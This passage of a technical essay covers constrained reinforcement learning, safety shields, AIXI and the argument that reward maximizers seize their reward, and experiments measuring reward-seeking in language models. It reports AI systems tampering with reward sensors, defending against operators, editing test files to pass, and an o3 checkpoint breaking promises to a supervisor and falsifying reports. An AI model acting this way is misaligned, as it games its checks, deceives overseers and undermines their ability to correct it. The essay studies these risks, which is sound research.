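- It treats the estimated reward and cost as straight-line functions of the weights, and the KL divergence as a quadratic one.
- It estimates all these quantities from a sample of episodes.
- It solves a large system of equations approximately, using the conjugate gradient method.
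- If the resulting step breaks the limit according to the sample, it shortens the step until the estimate is acceptable.
- If no step in the trust region meets the limit, it takes one that only reduces the cost. The bound doesn't cover this case.

Achiam and colleagues expected errors, so they also built in a safety margin. In most of their experiments, they increased the cost by a learned prediction of the chance that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state. CPO kept this increased cost close to its limit on simulated robots.

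The simpler alternative is a Lagrangian method, which trains the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost and adjusts λ as it goes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_C − d))

If the cost is 60, the limit is 25 and η is 0.01, λ rises by 0.35. It keeps rising until the policy comes within the limit. This adjustment always lags behind the policy, and the theory guarantees an acceptable policy only once learning has converged. In the 2017 experiments, the Lagrangian method often exceeded the limit during training.

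### How the methods compare in practice

In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei reached the opposite conclusion in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They built Safety Gym, a set of 18 tasks in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The table gives averages at the end of training, relative to PPO trained without constraints. TRPO is the trust-region method that CPO extends.

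| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |

CPO, which has a bound for each update, exceeded the limit by far more than the methods without one. Ray and colleagues attributed this to CPO's approximation errors and inferred that these tasks were harder than the earlier ones. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to CPO, because they left out the safety margin, tuned the settings by hand and ran each task with only three random seeds. They also applied the limit to the undiscounted total cost of a 1,000-step episode, whereas the theorem concerns discounted cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of its size.

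The gap has narrowed since then. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, compared twelve methods on nine tasks from Safety Gym's successor, with a limit of 25. These are some of the final costs:

| Task | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 19.6 | 24.3 |
| Humanoid | 18.3 | 25.5 |
| Hopper | 28.1 | 22.6 |
| PointGoal | 26.9 | 22.0 |
| CarGoal | 27.4 | 26.8 |
| CarButton | 33.3 | 25.8 |

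An agent whose final cost is within the limit may have exceeded it earlier in training. *SteinGate* (2026) found that standard CPO spent long periods near or above the limit, and that Lagrangian methods also exceeded it at times.

Safety constraints can also greatly reduce performance. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested seven constrained methods, though not CPO, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. PPO-Lagrangian kept the average cost below the limit in 96 percent of cases, but it was the best safe method in only two of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty. When the robots had to learn from camera images, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks, even without a constraint. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports better results for a newer method, which broke the limit in fewer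 than 0.5 percent of episodes on two tasks while earning close to the best reward.

None of these results confirms or refutes the bound for CPO, because at a discount factor of 0.99 the bound is compatible with almost any of them. An engineer choosing between the methods should rely on the measured costs.

### A shield around the learner

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) guarantee safety with a shield, a small program separate from the learner. The shield uses a safety rule and a rough model of the environment to allow only actions that can't lead to a violation.

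One of their examples is a controller for a 100-litre hot-water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The designer writes such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. With G for "always" and X for "at the next step", part of the rule is

G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

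The second line requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps.

The shield also needs an abstraction, a simplified model of what the environment can do. Here it specifies that 0 to 1 litres flow out each second, and that 1 to 2 litres flow in when the valve is open. It doesn't specify how likely each amount is or how much energy the heater uses, so the learner has to discover the energy use itself.

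An algorithm then treats the rule and the abstraction as a game. The controller sets the valve, and an opponent picks any flow that the abstraction allows. The algorithm marks as lost every state that breaks the rule. It then also marks as lost every state from which the opponent can force a lost state whatever the controller does, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The remaining states form the winning region. The shield permits an action only if it leads to the winning region whatever the opponent does.

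| Change | Worst case over three seconds | The shield permits it at |
|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | Level rises by 6 litres | 93 litres or less |
| Close the valve | Level falls by 3 litres | 4 litres or more |

The game for the tank has 602 states, and the computer built the shield in less than a second.

### Why the proof survives a neural network

The proof that the shield works is by induction. The tank starts in the winning region, where every state has at least one permitted action and every permitted action keeps the tank in the region, so the tank never breaks the rule. The proof makes no assumption about how the learner chooses among the permitted actions, so it holds whether the learner uses a table, a neural network or random choice. With a network, the value estimates may no longer be guaranteed to converge, but the safety proof doesn't depend on that guarantee.

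Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields with both tabular and deep Q-learners. The tabular learners crossed grid worlds with bombs and a moving opponent, and the deep learner drove a simulated car around a block. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

The shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions, or it can wait for the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Replacing an action is a kind of override, and it raises the same problem as the off-switch of deciding which action to credit with the reward. If the program credits the unsafe action that the learner proposed, training doesn't discourage the learner from proposing it again. Punishing the proposal helps, but doesn't guarantee that the final policy is safe. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

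### Where the idealization has moved

The proof depends on the abstraction, not the learner. If the real inflow can reach 3 litres a second, a valve that opens at 93 litres can raise the level to 102. Once the environment has broken the abstraction, the shield permits every action, because the algorithm counts any such state as a win for the controller in the game. A designer who wants a sensible response, such as shutting the inflow, has to add it separately.

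The shield must also observe the environment correctly. If the gauge reads 2 litres too low, the shield will open the valve at a true level of 95 litres, and the tank may overflow even though the abstraction is right. Experiments can easily hide this problem by giving the shield perfect information. In the submarine game Seaquest, Alshiekh and colleagues' deep Q-learner received only the screen's pixels, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. The shield enforced its rules without any violations, but it would not have perfect readings on a real submarine.

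Some recent tools avoid the modelling problem by working only in simulators. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents one that generates the model from the code of a grid world, so the two match by construction. This isn't possible outside a simulator. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a shield for a driving simulator. The shield's model was conservative and matched reality "most of the time", which was good enough in the experiments, but the designers had to tune it for each application.

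### Shields with learned or uncertain models

If nobody knows the right model, a program can try to learn it from data, but the shield may then treat an estimate as the truth. Suppose a robot near a ledge slipped in 2 of 100 recorded trials, and the designer will accept a 5 percent chance of a fall. A shield that uses only the estimated risk of 2 percent would let the robot continue. But a 95 percent confidence interval for the true risk extends to about 7 percent, which is above the limit. With 20 slips in 1,000 trials, it would extend only to about 3 percent.

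In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build this caution into the game by letting the opponent pick any probabilities consistent with the data. The shield tracks a budget, the chance of a violation still allowed, and permits an action only if the worst-case average of the budgets needed afterwards fits within the current budget. The resulting policy meets the safety threshold with high confidence, and the shield becomes less restrictive as data accumulate. In their experiments, shields built on single estimates of the probabilities sometimes failed to meet the threshold.

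This guarantee still assumes that the data come from the environment the agent will face. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes similar assumptions explicit. The environment doesn't change, and the designer knows every state and which states can follow which, but not the probabilities. If the ledge can collapse and the model has no collapsed state, more data about slipping won't make the model account for a collapse.

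*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further by revising the logical structure of the abstraction when the environment violates it. This is useful, but the repair happens after the violation.

When sensors are imperfect, a shield's safety guarantee can weaken with each step. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) proves that a shielded agent stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H, where β and γ are both probabilities. If their product is 0.99, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 37 percent after 100 steps and almost zero after 1,000. The guarantee holds only if the sensors' true errors lie within the range estimated from data.

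In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) give up the proof and instead train a network to predict whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely. Their method needs no complete model, and they report considerably safer training. But their guarantee depends on what the network has learned, and shielding was meant to avoid that dependence.

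### Can anyone build a good enough world model?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) aims to extend proofs of this kind to advanced AI in general. It uses a world model, a formal safety specification, and a verifier that checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The world model need not be complete, but it should allow for every relevant effect that could really occur.

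Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that this only moves the problem to showing that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend the time working out what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. He thinks that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees.

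Defenders reply that a proof can be useful even if the model isn't entirely accurate, as with proofs about aircraft controllers. They also suggest monitoring the AI's surroundings and switching it to a safe mode if those surroundings stop matching the model.

The water tank shows both the benefit and the drawback of a cautious model. The shield works with only an upper limit on the inflow. If that limit is 20 litres a second, the shield must keep the valve closed whenever the tank holds more than 39 litres. If the limit is 40 litres a second, opening the valve for three seconds could flood the tank at any water level, and keeping it closed could let the tank run dry. No controller can then win the game, so the model is useless even though it is correct.

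*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers objections to the proposal, and one reader replied by asking how anyone would produce a cautious model of human psychology. A model that allows for every reaction a person might have to a message would probably forbid the AI to send any, while a narrower model could miss the reaction that matters. Another commenter called it "risible" to claim that models can be both cautious and informative, though a third defended the proposal as a way to secure software.

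The critics seem right about open-ended tasks, at least for now, because the shields described above all work with far simpler environments. Software is more promising because people wrote down its rules.

### The four questions for constraints and shields

CPO's bound covers neural networks, so replacing a table with a network breaks none of its assumptions. The approximations in CPO's code do break them, but even without those approximations, the bound would permit any cost at a discount factor of 0.99. A shield can meet all the assumptions of its proof in a grid world, but in a physical system the designer can seldom be sure that the shield's model includes everything that could happen.

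The shielding result holds for any learner, and a weaker form holds when the probabilities are uncertain. Neither form holds when an event occurs that the model leaves out. For constrained learning, the success of Lagrangian methods suggests that the features CPO's proof relies on are not what keeps constraint violations low in practice.

CPO's theorem specifies how quickly safety weakens with distance from the ideal. The amount by which the agent may exceed the safety limit grows with the square root of the step size, so cutting the step size to a quarter only halves it. The basic shielding theorem has no margin for error. If the inflow is 2.4 litres a second instead of the assumed 2, that is enough to overflow the tank. A designer can add a margin by assuming a higher inflow, but the shield then forbids more actions.

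The benchmarks provide evidence about constrained learners because CPO could have done poorly on them, and in 2019 it did. The evidence for shields is weaker on the most important question, whether the model matches the world, because that can't be tested in the same simulator that supplied the model. An engineer could get better evidence by running the real system under supervision and logging every event that the abstraction excludes, since even one such event would show that the proof doesn't apply.

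## AIXI and the prediction that reward maximizers seize their reward

A shield's reliability depends on the world model its designer gives it. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a formal standard for general intelligence, doesn't need anyone to choose a model because it starts with every computable one and reweights them based on experience. It is also the usual example in a well-known result about the dangers of AI, which holds that an agent good enough at maximizing reward will take control of whatever delivers the reward.

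### A mixture of possible worlds

At each step, AIXI takes an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability of any sequence of percepts for any sequence of actions. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it averages over many of them:

ξ(e₁…e_t | a₁…a_t) = Σ w_ν · ν(e₁…e_t | a₁…a_t)

This average is a Bayes mixture, in which the weight w_ν is the agent's initial confidence in environment ν. As percepts arrive, each environment's share of the mixture grows or shrinks according to how well it predicted them.

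Suppose a warehouse robot puts boxes on a shelf. A display shows 1 if the box stays in place and 0 if it falls, and a sensor reads the display and sends the number to the robot as its reward. The robot considers three possible environments. In "Box", the reward is 1 when the box is on the shelf. In "Sensor", the reward is whatever number is in front of the sensor. In "Chance", the reward is 1 half the time, whatever happens. In ten attempts, eight boxes stay and earn 1, and two fall and earn 0. Boxes fall equally often in all three environments, so only the rewards affect the comparison. The program lengths in the table are invented.

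| Environment | Program length | Initial weight | Probability of these rewards | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/1,024 | 0.3% |
| Box | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 66.5% |
| Sensor | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1 | 33.2% |

Chance started with the most weight and lost nearly all of it. Box and Sensor made the same predictions, so Box is still exactly twice as likely as Sensor, and more boxes wouldn't change that ratio.

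AIXI assigns every computable environment ν an initial weight w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so each extra bit halves the weight. These weights are called the universal prior. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the exact definition, which also includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below.

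The mixture predicts well because it always assigns the actual percepts at least w_μ times the probability that the true environment μ assigns them. If Box is true, the robot's total surprise over its whole life is at most 5 bits more than if it had known the truth from the start. For an environment with a million-bit program, the limit is a million bits, which is large but finite. The limit applies only to predictions about what follows actions the agent actually takes.

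AIXI then chooses its next action by looking ahead to a final step *m*:

a_t = argmax Σ … max Σ (r_t + … + r_m) · ξ(e₁…e_m | a₁…a_m)

At each step, the formula takes a maximum over possible actions and a sum over possible percepts. AIXI therefore considers every plan, including plans that depend on later observations, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward. The formula can also discount future rewards instead of stopping at a final step.

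### Holding up a card

Suppose the robot can also hold a card with a 1 printed on it in front of the sensor, but can't stack boxes at the same time. Eighty percent of boxes stay on the shelf, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Plan | If Box | If Sensor | If Chance | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack boxes forever | 8 | 8 | 5 | 7.99 |
| Hold up the card forever | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3.34 |
| Hold it up once, and continue only if that earns 1 | 7.2 | 10 | 5 | 8.13 |

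The robot tries the card. The Sensor hypothesis is correct in the physical warehouse, because the robot's reward is whatever the sensor reads. The trial therefore earns a reward of 1, and the robot never stacks another box.

If we ignore Chance, trying the card is worthwhile whenever the odds of Sensor against Box exceed 4(1 − γ). The more weight the robot gives to the distant future, the lower those odds need to be.

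| Discount factor | Lowest confidence in Sensor | How much longer Sensor's program can be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29% | 1.3 bits |
| 0.99 | 3.8% | 4.6 bits |
| 0.999 | 0.4% | 8.0 bits |

### The premises of the argument

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne gave the general argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). In their example, a box displays a number for how well things are going in the world, and a camera reads it. They rely on six premises, which say roughly the following:

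1. The agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a person does, so it thinks of Sensor as well as Box.
2. It understands what it could gain and lose by learning more, and acts rationally on that.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. Testing one hypothesis against the other is cheap.
5. If its range of actions is rich enough, some plan gives it control over the reward.
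6. It can beat less capable opponents who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

The first four premises lead to the trial with the card, and the last two to lasting control. The agent also has a reason to defend its position. With a discount factor of 0.99, holding up the card forever is worth 100. If there is a 1 percent chance at each step that operators end the robot's rewards for good, the value falls to about 50, so the robot would give up a lot of reward to keep them away. Cohen and his co-authors expect a sufficiently advanced agent to keep using resources to make its reward more secure, to people's detriment.

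The fifth premise fails for a weak robot under supervision. In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, stacking boxes becomes the better plan once a trial has more than a 1.6 percent chance of getting the robot permanently switched off. The sixth premise removes this protection. It is a claim about the agent's abilities relative to ours, and no theorem about AIXI establishes it.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had reached a similar conclusion in 2011 with a more formal set-up. They gave universal agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs, and argued that a reward maximizer would use it to set its own reward to the maximum.

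### The choice of universal machine

AIXI meets the first two premises by construction, but the third depends on the programming language. A program's length varies with the universal machine that runs it, so AIXI is a family of agents, one for each machine. Any universal machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length, so the difference in weights is bounded, and enough data will outweigh it if the programs make different predictions. Box and Sensor make the same predictions until the robot tries the card, so data can't outweigh the difference before then. If Sensor's program is 100 bits longer than Box's on some machine, then at any of the discount factors above, the robot will stack boxes for as long as it runs.

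Jan Leike and Hutter proved a much stronger result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). For any computable policy that keeps expected future reward above some fixed positive amount, there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy. This prior gives a lot of weight to environments in which any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. Suppose the robot is 90 percent confident that it is in such an environment and that the policy is to stack boxes. Trying the card is then worth about 0.8, compared with about 8 for stacking. The robot therefore never tries the card, so it doesn't find out that its belief is wrong.

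This prior is contrived. Most people would expect a natural machine to give Sensor a reasonable weight, but nobody has defined "natural" precisely enough to prove it. The claim that AIXI seizes its reward is therefore false for some universal priors, and anyone who makes it is assuming something about the prior as well as the agent.

### Why the interruptible universal agent isn't AIXI

Even with an ordinary prior, AIXI can miss a better policy forever. If the robot's confidence in Sensor were 20 percent and its discount factor were 0.9, it would expect the trial to reduce its total discounted reward, so it would go on earning 0.8 per step when it could earn 1. AIXI explores only while it expects the information to increase its reward. Orseau showed that it is therefore not asymptotically optimal, meaning that in some computable environments its performance does not approach the best possible.

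This mattered for the interruption theorem because Orseau and Armstrong's definition requires a learner to approach the best value. They used a different agent, from earlier work by Tor Lattimore and Hutter. It goes through a list of deterministic computable environments and acts on the first one that fits its history, but keeps returning to random bursts of exploration indefinitely. Orseau and Armstrong proved that this agent satisfies the weaker, average version of safe interruptibility.

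An agent that never stops exploring will eventually hold up the card, whatever its initial bias. If tampering is the best policy in its environment, an agent guaranteed to approach the best value is also guaranteed to tamper. Orseau and Armstrong set this problem aside by assuming that the designers specified the right reward, so a safely interruptible agent could still seize its reward.

### Putting the agent inside its world

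AIXI is not part of the environment it acts on. It can consider environments in which a card covers the sensor, but not ones in which an operator rewrites its program. The argument about reward needs only the first kind, so this limitation doesn't undermine it directly, but it does make AIXI a poor guide to how an agent would protect itself. For example, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter showed in 2016 that AIXI treats the end of its existence as equivalent to a reward of 0 forever. It therefore tries to survive if its rewards lie between 0 and 1, but would prefer to stop existing if they lie between −1 and 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward is enough to cause this change, though it would make no difference to an ordinary agent that lives forever.

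The most direct repair is to have the agent treat its own actions as part of the world it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter analysed this version, which they call joint AIXI. It applies the universal distribution to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. They tested it on a very simple environment, where each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the agent's last action. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule easily. But for at least one sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the rewards it receives falls to zero.

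The result is limited because joint AIXI might never produce the sequence by its own choices. The sequence is uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter assumed that an adversary picks it. They also proved that the agent can learn any deterministic environment if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

They prefer an approach called reflective AIXI, which considers environments that contain agents like itself. It uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. A known procedure approximates such an oracle more closely the longer it runs, but nobody has shown that a procedure like this exists for AIXI itself.

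In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a full theory. Their agents form beliefs about "universes" that include both the agent and its surroundings, so they predict their own actions too. If the true universe is among those an agent considers (the "grain of truth" condition), its predictions converge to the truth. Predicting their own actions changes how the agents behave towards others. For example, an agent can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, because its own choice is evidence about what the copy will do.

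The change doesn't remove the motive for tampering. An embedded agent still plans to get as much reward as it can, and its hypotheses still include a universe in which the reward comes from the sensor. If the warehouse held several copies of the agent, its own decision to tamper would suggest that the others are tampering too, and it would also have to consider that operators might notice several idle robots sooner than one.

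### Bridges from AIXI to neural networks

Programmers have tried to build scaled-down versions of AIXI. Hutter's own time-limited version considers only programs up to a certain length, but there are about 10⁹⁰ programs of 300 bits, far too many to run. In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built a practical version. It replaces the universal mixture with one over a restricted class of models that predict the next bit from the last few, and it samples plans at random instead of searching all of them. The agent learned several small games from scratch, including a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. Its design is close to AIXI's, but in those games the simulator supplies the reward and no move can alter it, so the results don't show whether the agent would tamper with its reward if it could.

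The link between AIXI and neural networks is less direct. Chris Mingard and colleagues argued in *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor* (2025) that networks favour simple functions in roughly the way a universal prior does. They studied networks that classify strings of seven bits as 0 or 1. There are 128 such strings, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, most of them patternless. Each extra bit of complexity about doubles the number of functions but about halves the chance that a network with random weights computes any particular one, so the two effects cancel. Mingard and colleagues combined this bias with the training data using Bayes' rule, and the result closely predicted which functions trained networks learned. When they chose initial weights that weakened the bias, the networks generalized worse.

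This makes it more plausible that networks learn something like a Bayes mixture that gives simple hypotheses more weight. But Mingard and colleagues studied classification, which involves no planning or reward. A reinforcement learner's bias applies to its policy, whereas AIXI's prior applies to hypotheses about its environment. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) is more directly relevant. It presents a theory in which deep reinforcement learning moves from simple policies that perform badly to complex ones that perform well, and reports that training proceeded in such stages in a small grid world. A bias towards simple policies could work against reward-seeking, because "put the box on the shelf" may well be a simpler policy than "work out what determines the reward, then do whatever increases it".

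Simplicity in AIXI's sense may also have little to do with what trained agents pursue in new situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks, observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features of the training tasks drove how the agents generalized.

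### The objection that reward only shapes habits

Alex Turner attacked the analogy with AIXI in the 2022 post *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. His point is that reward has a different role in training than in AIXI's plans. A basic policy-gradient method changes the network's weights θ after each action by

Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

where b is the average reward, so actions that earn more than average become more likely. Nothing in the formula makes the network represent reward or want it. After training, the robot carries out the behaviour that the updates strengthened, even if nobody connects the sensor.

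In the warehouse example, AIXI holds up the card after ten boxes because it calculates that doing so might yield reward. A policy-gradient robot that has never held up the card has had no update that favours doing so. If it holds up the card by accident once in 10,000 steps on average, the chance that it does so at least once in 1,000 steps of training is about 10 percent. Wyeth accepts this distinction in *Modeling versus Implementation*, noting that AIXI explicitly plans to maximize reward, while standard reinforcement learning agents are trained on a reward signal and later execute learned behaviours.

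Turner's argument is strong for a robot that learns from scratch, but weaker for a language model, which has been trained on text about graders and reward before reinforcement learning begins. Such a model could reason about its grader without ever having tampered with one, and if that reasoning raised its scores, training would strengthen it. Experiments would have to determine whether this happens.

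### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An agent like AIXI should act at once on new information about what earns reward, while a model with purely learned habits should not respond to it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this difference to measure reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about the grader, the process that scores its outputs.

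They trained copies of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that presented a false claim as true. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite, while in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed. The documents never showed an AI following either preference. If both copies then lean towards the style they believe the grader likes, they can't be doing so to please users. An earlier version without the second authority had failed because models assumed that all the authorities wanted the same thing.

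Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison, but the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. For each checkpoint they trained 36 copies, covering three points of coding style and every pairing of four authorities, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the later checkpoints followed the grader more, whichever authority it conflicted with. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they weren't simply following documents more in general.

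Another test measured honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then couldn't complete its task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column gives the gap in log-odds, calculated here from the rounded percentages. Højmark and colleagues use log-odds for coding style because percentages near 0 or 100 can't fall or rise much further.

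| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint also falsified reports in another scenario much more often when it believed that the grader wanted results.

Reinforcement learning that rewards cheating seems to have a similar effect. Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks that they learned to pass by editing the test files. The one based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its coding style towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

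Editing the test files is a small-scale version of holding up the card. But the models did it because training had rewarded it, which fits Turner's account as well as the one based on AIXI. The models' greater sensitivity to coding preferences is harder to explain as a habit, because the documents never mentioned test files.

The main evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. For a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Højmark and colleagues, who had to adjust their own documents many times, had warned that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work properly. Even so, the Olmo result is a reason not to assume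 that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Whether a training run produces reward-seeking may depend on how varied its environments are. Suppose a run has 100,000 episodes. If they all use the same environment, a habit that works there can be reinforced in every episode. If they are split evenly among 1,000 environments, a habit that works in only one can be reinforced in just 100 episodes, while a general strategy such as "work out what the grader rewards" can still be reinforced in all 100,000. The forum post *Physics of RL* studies a toy model of this kind, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start.

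Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a formal framework for such questions. Its central tool, Trait Selection Decomposition, lets researchers measure how much each training pressure contributed to a change in how often a model shows some trait. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines. Researchers could use it to test whether variety has the same effect in real training as in the toy model. If so, variety might help explain why small training runs and large commercial ones differ, though nobody has shown that it explains the difference between Olmo and o3.

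The toy model offers an explanation of why a model might seek reward. The theory of AIXI doesn't, because AIXI maximizes reward by definition. But if training selects whatever scores well, the prediction also becomes less specific. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that training would favour equally. For instance, a model might satisfy its grader only to avoid modification. It would look the same as a reward-seeker in Højmark and colleagues' tests but might have no interest in the reward channel once training was over.

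### Does AIXI refute plans or predict behaviour?

Wyeth thinks idealized models are better at showing why a plan fails than at showing that it works. This view can be tested on a simple plan, which is to reward a system whenever people are satisfied with it so that it comes to pursue their satisfaction. AIXI with an ordinary prior is a counterexample, since it can receive those rewards and still take over the sensor. A counterexample needs only one prior, so Leike and Hutter's strange priors don't save the plan. They would matter a great deal to someone guaranteeing that the plan works, because that person would have to show that the real system's biases resemble the helpful priors and not the others.

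So far this supports Wyeth, and the late o3 checkpoint is a practical example of the same failure. If a developer had seen the checkpoint keep its promises while it believed the grader rewarded honesty, they would have been wrong to conclude that it valued honesty.

But AIXI is a counterexample only to plans whose reasoning would apply to AIXI. Someone who follows Turner might propose to train a robot so that it never experiences tampering, and to rely on the habits it forms. This plan assumes that the robot doesn't plan for reward, so AIXI, which plans for reward by definition, doesn't refute it. The plan still needs evidence of its own, and the evidence about o3 bears on it because it suggests that training produces more than habits. Wyeth's asymmetry therefore holds, but it supports confident pessimism less than people sometimes think.

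### The four questions for AIXI

Real systems violate nearly every assumption about AIXI, but the argument doesn't depend on most of them. The robot with three hypotheses reached for the card without unlimited computation or a universal prior. It only had to plan for reward and give the Sensor hypothesis significant weight, so those are the assumptions to check in a trained model.

As far as anyone has shown, the prediction that reward maximizers seize their reward still holds when the agent is part of its environment. It fails under some priors, and for agents with a fixed set of habits that never included tampering with reward.

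How close an agent must be to the ideal for the prediction to hold depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In the example, a robot that never tries the card loses 1.6 percent of the best expected value at a discount factor of 0.9, and 7.1 percent at 0.99. A robot that loses less than this must sometimes try the card. With the shorter horizon, a slightly imperfect optimizer could easily keep stacking boxes and never try it.

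The independent evidence shows that at least one large training run made a model more responsive to what it believed its grader would reward, but not that the model would take control of the grader. Højmark and colleagues' method could test for that more directly. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents describing a way to set its own score and another on documents saying no such way exists, then count how often each copy looks for one.

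## Fine-tuning with a penalty for leaving an imitated policy

If an agent that plans for reward grows more dangerous as it nears the maximum reward, a developer can try to stop it from getting there. A popular method is to penalize the agent for acting differently from people the developer trusts. The developer can't write down those people's policy, so she trains a network to imitate them and compares the agent with that network. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved that this penalty would not reliably constrain a capable agent, even with an ideal imitator, and then found part of the same problem in a language model.

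### How the penalty works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that people wrote, which makes it an imitator. Many then fine-tune it by reinforcement learning, often with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a policy that maximizes this reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, so developers typically subtract a penalty and maximize

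E[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here E[r] is the average reward, π is the agent's policy, π₀ is the base policy (the imitator), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. If the base policy gives some answer one time in 1,000 and the agent always gives it, the divergence is about 10 bits, or 6.9 nats. This is also the average amount of evidence an observer gets, from watching the agent, that it is not the base policy.

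Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best policy under this penalty is the base policy reweighted by reward. Each output's probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose a base model flatters the user in 10 percent of its answers, and the reward is 1 for flattery and 0 otherwise. With β at 0.5, the best policy flatters 45 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, it flatters 99.96 percent of the time, and with no penalty it always flatters.

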